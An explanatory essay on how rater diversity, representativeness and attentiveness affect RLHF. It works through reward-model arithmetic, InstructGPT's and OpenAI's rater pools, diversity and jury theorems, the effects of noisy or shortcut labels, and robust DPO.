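# Do Diverse and Attentive Human Raters Produce Better Alignment Signals in RLHF?

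## How human ratings train a model, and the claim about raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model is a program that generates text by predicting which words come next. It gains fluency and a great deal of knowledge from pre-training, which trains it to make these predictions on a vast body of text. Pre-training alone gives developers little control over the model's behaviour, because the text contains abuse and nonsense as well as good advice, and the model reproduces all of them. RLHF makes the model more likely to give answers that people rate well. It suits qualities such as tact and helpfulness, which most people recognise but would struggle to write down as a rule.

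Raters, also called annotators or labellers, are the people who judge the model's answers. The rater pool is everyone whose judgements enter one training set. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the standard procedure in 2017. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) described it in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models. Developers have since added methods that rely less on human ratings, but they still hire many people to rate answers.

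### The claim in two strengths

If a model learns from raters what people want, it seems the model can be no better than its raters. The strong form of this claim is that the raters' reliability, diversity and engagement limit alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people want from it, and that nothing a developer does later in training can overcome that limit. The weak form is that better raters, other things equal, give a better model.

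One well-supported case of a model that behaves better than the people who rated it would refute the strong form of the claim, but not the weak form. Refuting the weak form would require using better raters, holding the prompts, the number of ratings and the training method fixed, and finding no gain. The condition "other things equal" also matters in practice, because a developer with a fixed budget who pays more for each rating gets fewer ratings. Casper and colleagues count this trade-off between cost and quality among the problems that RLHF cannot fully avoid.

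### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user writes: "My father has asked to borrow money for the third time this year. How do I tell him no?" The model generates two answers. Answer A is a kind, three-sentence refusal that the user could send as is. Answer B is four paragraphs long, opens by praising the question, and urges the user to reconsider because families should help one another. A rater picks A. The training set gains one comparison, made up of the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice. The comparison doesn't show whether she disliked B's flattery, its length, or its view of what children owe their parents.

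The developer then trains a reward model on many such comparisons. This is usually a language model with its last layer altered, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired contests, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two answers have equal scores, the formula gives A a probability of 0.5. If A's score is higher by 0.8, the probability is 0.69, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives the raters' choices a higher probability. A choice changes the model very little if the formula already gave it a high probability, and changes it more if the model had scored the rejected answer higher. After thousands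 of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen.

Only the gap between the two scores matters, and it doesn't reflect why raters disagreed. If seven raters in ten choose A, the best-fitting gap for that pair is about 0.85, whether the other three chose B because they were distracted or because they sincerely believe that a grown child should pay.

In the last step the developer trains the language model itself. The model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for differing too much from the starting model because, as Casper and colleagues note, models often learn to produce nonsensical text without one. If all goes well, the rater's choice of answer A shapes replies to questions she never read, and a user who later asks how to turn down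 a sister's request gets a short, kind draft.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons but omits the reward model and the reinforcement learning (Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). It adjusts the language model directly to make answer A more likely relative to answer B.

### Who the raters have been

The best-known early pool of raters is the one behind InstructGPT, the models that OpenAI built from GPT-3 before it released ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates sat a screening test that measured how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups and how well they spotted harmful answers. OpenAI trained those who passed, wrote detailed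 instructions for them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts, and over 96 per cent of the dataset was in English.

This small team had a large effect. Raters preferred the biggest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of cases. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Part of the improvement came from example answers that the contractors wrote by hand. OpenAI trained the model on these before it used any rankings. The result may be biased, because the judges were mostly the same contractors whose preferences had shaped the model.

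Ouyang and colleagues checked this in two ways. They hired a second group of raters from the same vendors, who produced no training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the raters who had. They also split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the unfamiliar group with 69.6 per cent accuracy, against 72.4 per cent for raters they had trained on. So InstructGPT had not merely learned the idiosyncratic preferences of particular contractors. But the raters all came from the same two vendors, so we can't learn much from these tests about people whom those vendors would never have supplied. Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree.

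Any two training raters judged the same item alike 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had tossed coins. If every comparison divided the pool in the same proportion, that rate would put about 84 raters in 100 on the majority side. The training raters had been chosen with a screening test, yet the held-out raters, who had not taken one, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3 per cent. I would therefore be wary of any argument that treats agreement as a direct measure of rater quality.

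Casper and colleagues report from OpenAI's figures that roughly half of these contractors were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and that roughly half were between 25 and 34 years old. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and OpenAI's researchers.

Much of what outsiders know about current practice comes from leaks. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, described an OpenAI project that employs hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations. A rater picks a task from a dashboard and reads a user's prompt, without the username but sometimes with a "user memories summary" that can include where the user lives. The rater summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of generated answers. According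 to one guide, the style of answers should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, which relays details of the investigation, raters score answers from one to seven, a firm called Crossing Hurdles does some of the recruiting, and raters are paid through Mercor, an AI-training company. One contractor reported pay of more than $50 an hour, but The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* places that contractor in North America, so the figure may not hold for the rest of the workforce. The same contractor complained that the guidelines change often and sometimes contradict one another. If so, two careful raters who learned the rules a month apart could score the same answer differently.

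Raters on the project mark answers down for flattery, emojis, a patronising tone and claims to personal experience. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that they do not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. But the guide that Cox quotes calls for accurate assistance, and the published accounts do not make clear how much checking raters do.

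Scores on a seven-point scale can be turned into comparisons (a six beats a four), and they also give some idea of how strongly the rater felt. But one person's five may be another's six, and Casper and colleagues warn that scores are more prone than comparisons to inconsistency between raters. How OpenAI uses the Lily scores can only be inferred, since the leaked material, as The Insider notes, does not name the model in training. Lily is also only part of the workforce. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, cites an internal document according to which some projects have more than ten thousand contractors, and quotes one contractor who handed the work to AI and another who sometimes chose at random.

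Developers publish little about their raters. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, used ten questions to review the public documentation of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen). He found that developers mostly explain the form of the rating task, but give limited detail on how they select and train raters or on how raters' backgrounds might affect the data. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, state his finding more strongly, writing that after 2022 major models "virtually stopped reporting" on these matters. Outsiders therefore cannot look up who rated two current commercial models and check whether the better model had the better pool of raters. Tests of the claim have to rely on experiments and on datasets whose makers describe their raters.

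### Where the claim comes from

The survey by Casper and colleagues is the usual starting point for the claim, though it is more careful than the strong form. It divides the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which would require a different approach. Casper and colleagues write that "selecting representative humans and getting them to provide quality feedback is difficult", but they classify this difficulty as tractable, along with simple mistakes from haste or inattention.

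The evidence behind the warning is suggestive. Besides OpenAI's figures, the survey cites Anthropic's report that 68 per cent of the raters it hired were white, and notes that OpenAI chose raters partly for their agreement with its own researchers. It also cites studies in which ChatGPT models grew more politically biased after RLHF. A skewed rater pool could explain the increase, but so could the instructions, the prompts or the training algorithm, and the survey says the exact cause is unclear.

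On this account, RLHF's fundamental problems mostly have causes other than rater quality. People cannot judge answers to very hard tasks well, even with time and full information. A reward model can generalise badly even from correct ratings. And one reward function cannot represent a society whose members want different things, however well a developer chooses the raters. RLHF would therefore still have serious faults with a perfect pool of raters. This supports the weak form of the claim and suggests that developers will often hit another limit before rater quality.

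The case for diversity has a more philosophical source. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that raters' knowledge and their social, cultural and political outlooks shape the model, so a homogeneous pool of raters produces a model fitted to a narrow set of expectations. They draw on an idea from the philosophy of science, that a viewpoint's blind spots become visible only when it is compared with others. Their example is primatology, where explanations of social hierarchy centred on male animals until more women entered the field.

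The analogy is imperfect because primatologists reached the correction by reading and answering one another's papers, whereas raters usually judge alone and a formula combines their choices. A dissenting rater adds one comparison to the data without persuading any other rater. González Barman and colleagues say that the process has to be well organised for diversity to help, but they offer an argument and no experiment, so how much a more varied pool would improve a model remains an empirical question.

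### Four qualities that a pool can have separately

"Better raters" can mean at least four things. Diversity is how much the raters in a pool differ in background or outlook. Representativeness is how closely the pool's make-up matches a stated target population, the people whose judgements the model is meant to reflect. Engagement is the attention and effort a rater gives to a judgement. Competence is a rater's ability to judge correctly when paying attention. People often cite evidence for one of these qualities to support a claim about another, so it helps to imagine pools that have only one.

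A developer building a chatbot to answer diabetes questions for adults in Portugal could recruit two hundred people from forty countries who have no medical knowledge and click through the task as fast as the page loads. That pool would be diverse, but not engaged, competent or representative of Portuguese adults. Twelve friends from an Oslo chess club who read every answer twice but look nothing up would be engaged, but they are much alike, do not resemble Portuguese adults, and cannot tell a safe insulin dose from a dangerous one. Five diabetes specialists from one Boston hospital would be competent, but they would have few of the other qualities if they rated between appointments and read only the first line of each answer.

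A pool of raters can be representative without being diverse if the target population itself varies little. A chatbot for Portuguese adults can't illustrate this, because Portuguese adults vary and a pool that matched them would too. Suppose instead that the product is a study assistant for first-year nursing students at one small college, nearly all of them eighteen and from the same town. Thirty students drawn at random would represent the target population well but vary little. They might also pay no attention if they rated responses on the last afternoon of term, and they do not yet know enough to catch an error about drug doses.

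OpenAI screened InstructGPT's raters for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. That sensitivity is a kind of competence, skill at anticipating what others would want, and a pool of very similar people could have plenty of it. Xu and colleagues instead ask for representativeness. They compare building a rater pool to running a survey, where researchers first define the target population and then recruit people to fill quotas.

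The quality a developer should look for in raters depends on their role. Coyne points out that a developer who wants raters to extend its own judgement to new cases should pick people likely to decide as it would. A developer who wants evidence about facts needs expert raters. If raters are meant to speak for the public, the developer needs a random or representative sample and has no good reason to drop a rater for giving unexpected answers.

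## What "better" means, and why variety among raters might help

A pool of raters could be excellent for one prompt and useless for another. One user might ask how long to boil a sealed jar of green beans so that it will keep on a shelf, another might write that she has just passed her driving test on the fourth attempt, and a third might ask whether his country should bring back compulsory military service. The question about beans has a right answer whatever anyone thinks, the reply to the new driver is mostly a matter of style, and the public is divided on military service. Yet the three judgments look alike in the training data, because each is a rater's choice between two answers.

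### Three roles for a rater

Coyne calls the three roles that raters can play extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension role, raters apply the developer's judgement to more cases than the developer has time to decide. If the developer wants short congratulations without exclamation marks, a good rater picks the short answer to the new driver even if she would have liked more fuss. The developer loses nothing by overruling her, because she was only guessing what it would choose. It can check her work against labels from its own staff and treat disagreement between raters as noise. Coyne places InstructGPT's raters in this role, partly because OpenAI's researchers used a soft cut-off of 75 per cent agreement with themselves when choosing them. He calls concerns about diversity "misplaced" in this role and expects a well-chosen pool to resemble the developer's staff.

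That goes a little too far, because Coyne allows that a developer's preference can refer to other people. For example, a developer may want the model to avoid whatever a community finds insulting. Raters who know that community would then extend the developer's judgement better than raters who resemble the developer's staff. Coyne treats OpenAI's screening of raters for sensitivity to different groups as a minor inconsistency in an extension project, but his exception seems to cover it.

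In the evidence role, raters tell the developer something it doesn't already know. For the green beans, that something is a fact, so competence matters most. Boiling water does not destroy the spores that cause botulism, so the beans need a pressure canner. A rater who knows this will reject any answer that gives a boiling time, while one who doesn't may well prefer an answer that confidently gives one. Variety can still help with factual questions if it adds knowledge the pool lacked or mistakes that offset one another.

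Raters can also supply evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether a joke about the three failed tests would offend readers in Japan. A developer could hire a few people who are good at predicting such reactions, but the default is to ask a representative sample. Raters may also have to judge whether an answer might harm someone. Coyne argues that people affected by a decision can often anticipate harms that outsiders miss, drawing on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know. If so, diversity is close to necessary for judging harm, and proportional representation may not be enough, because a pool that mirrors the population could include almost nobody from a small group.

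Raters with authority settle a question on behalf of a population. Coyne's main example is whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy. For the question about military service, the raters' choice would give the developer a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not they are likely to be correct. A lone contractor lacks this authority, but Coyne suggests that a group might acquire it if it is a random or representative selection of the public and the developer consents to be bound by its choice. One can object that the developer still picks the prompts, writes the instructions and pays the raters. Coyne replies that governments also create agencies that then operate at arm's length from them. This reply is fair, but a developer that operates at arm's length has to keep raters who disagree with it. If it selects raters for agreement while advertising public input,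 it appears to share responsibility for the model's behaviour while in fact keeping it.

The three prompts overlap more than the roles do. Coyne assigns tone mainly to the developer, which has a reputation at stake and something like a property right in how its product communicates, but he treats whether a tone is culturally appropriate as a question about community standards. A single answer on military service can also contain a false claim about its cost, sound brusque and take a side. Coyne therefore recommends rating each quality separately, using a suitable pool of raters for each. He concedes that this takes more computing power and leaves open how to weigh the results against one another.

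### When errors cancel

The mathematical case for variety applies to the evidence role. Coyne's example of that role is a 2022 Anthropic project that let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. The researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would do about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

The average of several raters' estimates can be more accurate than most of the individual estimates. Suppose three raters estimate what percentage of the claims in a long answer are correct. The true value is 60, and the raters say 50, 60 and 85. Their average is 65, which is off by 5, while the individual estimates are off by 10, 0 and 25.

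To see the general relation, call the true value t, each rating x, and the average of the ratings m. Any rater's error splits into two parts:

x − t = (x − m) + (m − t)

Square both sides and average over the raters. The squares of the two parts give the variance of the ratings and the squared error of their average. Squaring also produces a cross term, 2(x − m)(m − t), but this averages to zero because the ratings' deviations from their own average always cancel. Rearranging what remains gives:

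crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the ratings

The individual squared errors in the example are 100, 0 and 625, which average 241.7. The ratings differ from their mean of 65 by 15, 5 and 20, so their variance is (225 + 25 + 400)/3, or 216.7. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives 25, the square of the crowd's error of 5.

The social scientist Scott Page calls this the Diversity Prediction Theorem. It holds for any set of ratings, and since a variance is never negative, the crowd's squared error can't exceed the average squared error of its members. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that the average rating is therefore expected to be more accurate than a rating picked at random, and that the same is true for many other measures of error. The average can still be less accurate than the best rater.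 In the example, the second rater is exactly right, so a developer who could identify him in advance would do better to use only his rating.

Adding variety increases the variance, which is subtracted, but it also changes the individual errors, so the crowd's error can rise or fall. Suppose the rater who said 60 is replaced by someone who says either 45 or 90. Either replacement raises the variance to 316.7. With the 45, the average individual squared error rises to the same figure, so the crowd is exactly right. With the 90, the average individual squared error rises to 541.7, and the crowd's squared error is 225, nine times what it was. The 45 helps because it offsets the error of the rater who said 85, whereas the 90 errs in the same direction.

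Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, accuses Page of a basic mathematical error in using the identity to advocate diversity, and stresses that ability and diversity play unequal parts in it. If every rater is accurate, the crowd must be accurate too, but a large variance among raters doesn't guarantee an accurate crowd.

A developer rarely knows the errors in advance, so it has to consider how they tend to behave. Suppose each rater's error varies from item to item with variance s², and the errors of any two raters have correlation c. A correlation of 0 means that one rater's error is no guide to another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. The average of n ratings then has a variance of s²/n from the raters' separate errors, plus c·s²·(n − 1)/n from the tendency of pairs to err together. These add up to:

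variance of the average = s²[c + (1 − c)/n]

More raters shrink only the second term in the bracket. With s² set at 100, the formula gives:

| Raters per item | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 37 |
| 100 | 1 | 10.9 | 30.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 30.1 |

If raters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the variance never falls below 30, however many raters the developer hires. Four raters with independent errors would bring it down to 25. The best mathematical argument for a varied pool is that if people with different backgrounds or training make less similar mistakes, they lower this minimum.

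A varied pool of raters can produce a more accurate average even if each rater is less accurate. Suppose a uniform pool has an error variance (s²) of 100 and a correlation between raters' errors (c) of 0.3, while a varied pool has an s² of 200 and a c of 0.1. With a hundred raters per item, the variance of the average is 21.8 for the varied pool and 30.7 for the uniform pool. With two raters per item, the varied pool is worse, at 110 against 65. A developer that buys one or two ratings per item therefore gets little from variety on any single item. Any larger benefit depends on the reward model averaging over raters as it learns from many similar prompts.

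Demographic variety may not change c. Raters from forty countries who look up the same mistaken web page will make the same error. The formula also leaves out any bias common to all the raters, such as a shared belief that boiling makes beans safe. Page's more general version adds the square of that bias as a separate term, which would not shrink with more raters or less correlated ones. Careless slips mostly fall under the part that shrinks as n grows, if raters make them independently.

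### Juries and teams of problem solvers

Raters more often choose between two answers than estimate a number. The classic result for such choices is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. It assumes that one of two options is correct, that each voter picks it with the same probability p, and that voters err independently. If p is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises toward certainty as the group grows. With p at 0.6, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time with 11 voters and about 98 per cent with 101. If p is below one half, the majority's accuracy falls toward zero as the group grows. With p at 0.4, a majority of 101 voters is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

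In *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, Landemore and Sakai describe how democratic theorists use the theorem to support the idea that "more is smarter". Diversity is not one of the theorem's conditions. Varied raters help only to the extent that their errors are more independent, and they do harm if recruiting them lowers p below one half. In the green beans example, a large pool of lay raters could settle confidently on the dangerous answer.

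Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, make a stronger claim for variety. In their simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and the problem solvers are rules for finding a high value. Each rule consists of three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. A solver with these steps checks the point one place ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then checks four places ahead, and continues until no step leads to a higher value. In a group, the next solver starts where the last one got stuck.

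When solvers could take steps of up to 12 places, groups of ten random solvers reached an average value of 94.53, compared with 92.56 for groups of the ten best individual solvers. The best solvers resembled one another, so they tended to get stuck at the same points. With twenty solvers in each group, the random groups led by less than one point. Randomly chosen solvers were also only slightly less able than the best ones. In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3.

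Hong and Page also proved that, under four conditions, there is some group size at which randomly drawn solvers outperform an equal number of the best performers from a larger draw. The conditions are that no solver ever moves to a worse point, that no solver always finds the best point, that at every point except the best, at least one solver moves on, and that a single solver is best on average.

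The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once repaired. It fails if two points have equal values, because a solver can then move from one to the other without improving, and the whole group can remain below the best point. Ruling out such ties repairs the theorem. Her counterexample has four points and three solvers, and is small enough to check by hand.

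To explain why the repaired version is trivial, Thompson imagines six solvers. A group of fifty drawn at random from the six, with repeats allowed, will very probably include all of them, and together they always find the best point. The best fifty of 10,000 draws will very probably all be copies of one solver, and they do no better than one copy. Since an employer can't hire clones, Thompson concludes that the theorem has no bearing on whom to recruit. She also reproduced Hong and Page's simulation result. But when she built groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups, so she attributes the result to randomness.

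*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) dismisses Thompson's mathematical criticisms as "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant to the validity of the theorem" and says that she fails to appreciate how social scientists use mathematics, though it finds considerable value in her discussion of randomness. Daniel Singer disputes her point about randomness too in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). Answering such replies, Romaniega gives a version of the theorem without clones in which ability beats diversity.

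Later work limits how far the simulation's result applies. Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, varied how random the landscape of values was, found that the result depended on it, and advised against broad readings. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* notes that random groups tend to be more varied than groups of experts when the landscape is rugged enough and there are many ways to search it. A replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. The reading that holds up best is Mayo-Wilson's modest one, that Hong and Page showed "choose the best individuals" is not true by definition.

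Even on a generous reading, Hong and Page's result transfers poorly to RLHF. Their solvers share one value function, so they all recognise a better point when one of them finds it. Developers have no such function, which is why they hire raters. The solvers also take over where another got stuck, which raters usually don't do. Contractors who took turns rewriting an answer, with an agreed test of improvement, would be a closer match.

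*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* draws a more usable distinction from earlier research, in which diversity tended to matter more than individual ability for estimating a quantity, while ability tended to matter more for hard technical problems. That would favour a varied pool for judging how long a typical reader would take to finish an answer, and a specialist for the beans example.

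### Speaking for a population

When raters act with authority, there may be no error to cancel. Suppose answer 1 to the question about military service takes a side and answer 2 declines to. Group A picks answer 1 in 80 per cent of cases and group B in 20 per cent. The target population is half A and half B, so its overall support for answer 1 is 50 per cent. But group A makes up 70 per cent of the raters, and the pool's support is:

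0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

With 100 labels, chance could put the observed figure between 52 and 72 per cent. With 10,000 labels it would usually fall between 61 and 63, so more data makes the developer more confident in the wrong number. Better quality checks would not help either, because the raters may all be attentive and sincere. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices scores answer 1 about 0.49 higher, whereas a representative pool would give a gap of zero.

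The developer can correct the skew by counting each group A label as 0.71 of a label and each group B label as 1.67, which restores the 50 per cent. To do this, it must have recorded each rater's group. Its group B raters must also resemble the rest of group B, which is doubtful if they all came through one freelance website. With uneven weights, 10,000 labels are also only about as informative as 8,400 from a balanced pool.

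In this example the evenly split pool was both the most varied and the representative one, so it is easy to confuse variety with representativeness. If the population were 90 per cent group A, 74 per cent of it would support answer 1. The skewed pool's 62 per cent would be closer to that figure than the even pool's 50 per cent, so making the raters more diverse would move the result further from the population's view. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* distinguishes representative diversity from the "egalitarian" diversity in Hong and Page's model, and warns that confusing such concepts leads to unjustified inferences.

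The same arithmetic applies when a developer only wants evidence of what the population prefers, but in that case a skilled pollster who predicted the 50 per cent exactly could replace the whole pool at lower cost. She could not replace it under the authority role, because nobody gave her the standing to decide. Coyne adds that some people think minorities should have influence even where their numbers are too small to earn them a seat. A developer who agrees would recruit more raters from those groups than their share of the population would give them, and accept a less representative pool.

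## How careless ratings change what the model learns

A rater who has stopped reading the answers still has to choose one. If he chooses at random, his choices carry no information about the answers, but they don't favour any kind of answer either, so the reward model's preferences stay in the right order. If he follows a rule, such as picking whichever answer looks longer, the reward model can learn that rule, which can reverse its preferences. An audit might find the same number of bad labels in both cases.

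### Raters who answer at random

Consider again the user whose father has asked for a third loan, with the kind three-sentence refusal as answer A and the flattering four paragraphs as answer B. Let P be the probability that an attentive rater prefers A, and let a share q of all ratings come from people who in effect toss a coin. Half of those coin tosses land on A, so the share of recorded comparisons that favour A is:

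observed preference = q/2 + (1 − q)P

If P is 0.75 and q is 0.3, the observed preference is 0.15 + 0.525, or 0.675. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. That gap is ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, with attentive raters alone, and ln(0.675/0.325), or 0.73, with the random answers mixed in.

Answer A still scores higher, and subtracting one half from both sides of the formula shows that it always will:

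observed preference − 1/2 = (1 − q)(P − 1/2)

Random answers shrink A's lead but can't reverse it, and the lead disappears only if everyone answers at random. They also distort the relative size of preferences, because strong preferences shrink proportionally more than mild ones. Suppose 30 per cent of answers are random. If 95 per cent of attentive raters prefer A, the gap falls by half, from 2.94 to 1.48. If 75 per cent prefer A, it falls by a third. No gap can exceed 1.73, even if every attentive rater agrees. The reward model therefore underestimates how much worse attentive raters consider a glaring fault than a minor one.

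Random ratings also give the developer less information for its money. They shrink A's lead to 70 per cent of its true size, and sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels. To measure the lead as precisely as before, the developer needs about 1/0.7², or 2.04, times as many labels. For this pair the figure is closer to 2.4, because a more even split also varies more from sample to sample. A thousand ratings, 30 per cent of them random, are therefore worth between 400 and 500 attentive ones.

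Researchers usually report the flip rate instead of q. The flip rate is the share of comparisons whose label is the opposite of the rater's considered judgement or of a reference label. Half of all random answers match what the rater would have chosen after reading, so a dataset with 30 per cent random answers has a flip rate of only 15 per cent. Doubling the flip rate gives the equivalent share of random answers, so a dataset with 40 per cent of its labels flipped is as bad as one with 80 per cent random answers.

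### Raters who take a shortcut

Suppose attentive raters prefer the shorter of two answers 60 per cent of the time, but a share q of ratings come from people who always pick the longer one because it looks like more work went into it. The share of all ratings that favour the shorter answer is then 0.6(1 − q), which drops below one half once q exceeds one sixth. When q is 0.3, that share is 0.42, and the reward model scores the longer answer 0.32 higher than the shorter one. It would have scored the longer answer 0.41 lower if it had been trained only on the attentive raters' ratings.

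The table compares the two kinds of carelessness. The middle columns give the recorded preference for the shorter answer when 30 per cent of ratings are careless.

| Attentive raters who prefer the shorter answer | 30% answer at random | 30% always pick the longer | Share of shortcut ratings that reverses the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53.5% | 38.5% | over 9% |
| 60% | 57% | 42% | over 17% |
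| 75% | 67.5% | 52.5% | over 33% |
| 90% | 78% | 63% | over 44% |

The tipping point is 1 − 1/(2P), so a shortcut does the most harm when attentive raters only slightly prefer one answer, as they often do on length or tone. It takes far more careless raters to make a reward model score an answer higher when nearly everyone can see it is bad.

The flip rate does not reveal this effect. When one rating in six follows the shortcut, only 10 per cent of comparisons are flipped, because four in ten of those ratings would have favoured the longer answer anyway. Yet the shorter answer loses its whole lead. If random answering had produced the same flip rate, the shorter answer would still have won 58 per cent of comparisons. As with a skewed pool of raters, collecting more labels only makes the developer more certain of the wrong result.

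A rater who always clicks the left-hand answer is harmless if the software shuffles which answer appears on the left, because his ratings are then as good as random. Shuffling doesn't help when a rater always picks the longer answer, because length is part of the answer itself. The pattern of carelessness can therefore matter more than its amount, so a developer needs to find out both how many errors its raters make and whether those errors correlate with some property of the answers.

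### Experiments that flip labels on purpose

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) deliberately added bad labels to measure the damage such labels do. Their 770-million-parameter language model is now outdated, but later studies have flipped labels in much the same way.

Gao and colleagues used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. For each task they trained a larger reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. They generated eight answers to each prompt with the small model, paired them at random, and used the reward model to label the better answer in each pair. They then corrupted between 5 and 50 per cent of the labels and trained the small model on the resulting data with DPO. They measured success by the win rate, here the share of test prompts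 on which the reward model scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's.

They produced the errors in three ways. Random noise gives every label the same chance of flipping, much as random answering does. Stochastic noise flips labels more often when the two answers have similar scores, as happens when a rater finds close calls hard. Gaussian noise adds a random error to each answer's score before the two are compared, as if the rater had slightly misjudged each answer.

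When fewer than 30 per cent of labels were flipped, flipping another 10 percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45 per cent, where the trained model won more than half of its comparisons with the starting model. At 50 per cent it won fewer than half, so training had made it worse.

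The random-answer model makes this curve less surprising. At a flip rate of ε, equal precision takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as it would with no flips. A dataset is therefore as informative as a clean one about a sixth of its size at a flip rate of 30 per cent, a twenty-fifth at 40 per cent and a hundredth at 45 per cent. If the dataset is large, even a hundredth can still teach a model something. At 50 per cent the labels carry no information, and training presumably just moves the model away from its starting point in arbitrary directions.

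Gao and colleagues also found no significant difference between their types of noise at any given flip rate, and took this to suggest that only the rate matters. This doesn't contradict the shortcut model, because none of their noise types was a shortcut. Stochastic and Gaussian noise concentrate errors on close pairs, but the errors don't favour long answers or any other kind. With all three types, the better answer still wins more than half of the comparisons on average, as it does when raters answer at random. The finding is good evidence that it matters little whether undirected errors fall mostly on close pairs or equally on all pairs, but it isn't evidence about errors that favour one kind of answer.

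The type of noise did matter when the researchers tried to repair the damage. Discarding pairs with similar scores improved the trained model under stochastic and Gaussian noise, even when this removed over half of the data. It didn't help with random noise, which affects clear-cut pairs as often as close ones. These results somewhat overstate how well the filter would work in practice, because the researchers identified close pairs using the same reward model that defined the correct ratings, and developers don't have such a model. Simpler remedies, such as a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, generally failed.

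### Robust DPO

A developer can change the loss, the number that training reduces, instead of filtering the data. The ordinary loss for one comparison is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice. If the model gives A a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.36 when the label says A and 1.20 when it says B. A flipped label therefore penalises the model for a correct prediction, and the penalty is larger when the model is more confident.

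Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, cancel this penalty on average. Their loss subtracts a portion of what the loss would have been had the label pointed the other way:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2ε)

Let the flip rate be 0.2 and let A be the better answer. If the label is correctly A, the corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.357 − 0.2 × 1.204)/0.6, or 0.074. If the label is wrongly B, it is (0.8 × 1.204 − 0.2 × 0.357)/0.6, or 1.486. Since 20 per cent of labels are wrong, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × 0.074 + 0.2 × 1.486, or 0.357, which is the same as the loss with a clean label.

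The correction doesn't identify which labels are wrong. It makes a flipped label push the model harder in the wrong direction than ordinary DPO would, but it also makes correct labels push harder, and there are more of them. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proved that robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as ordinary DPO needs with clean data, which is the same factor as in the random-answer model and equals 2.04 at a flip rate of 15 per cent. The correction removes the distortion, but the developer needs these extra labels to make up for the lost information.

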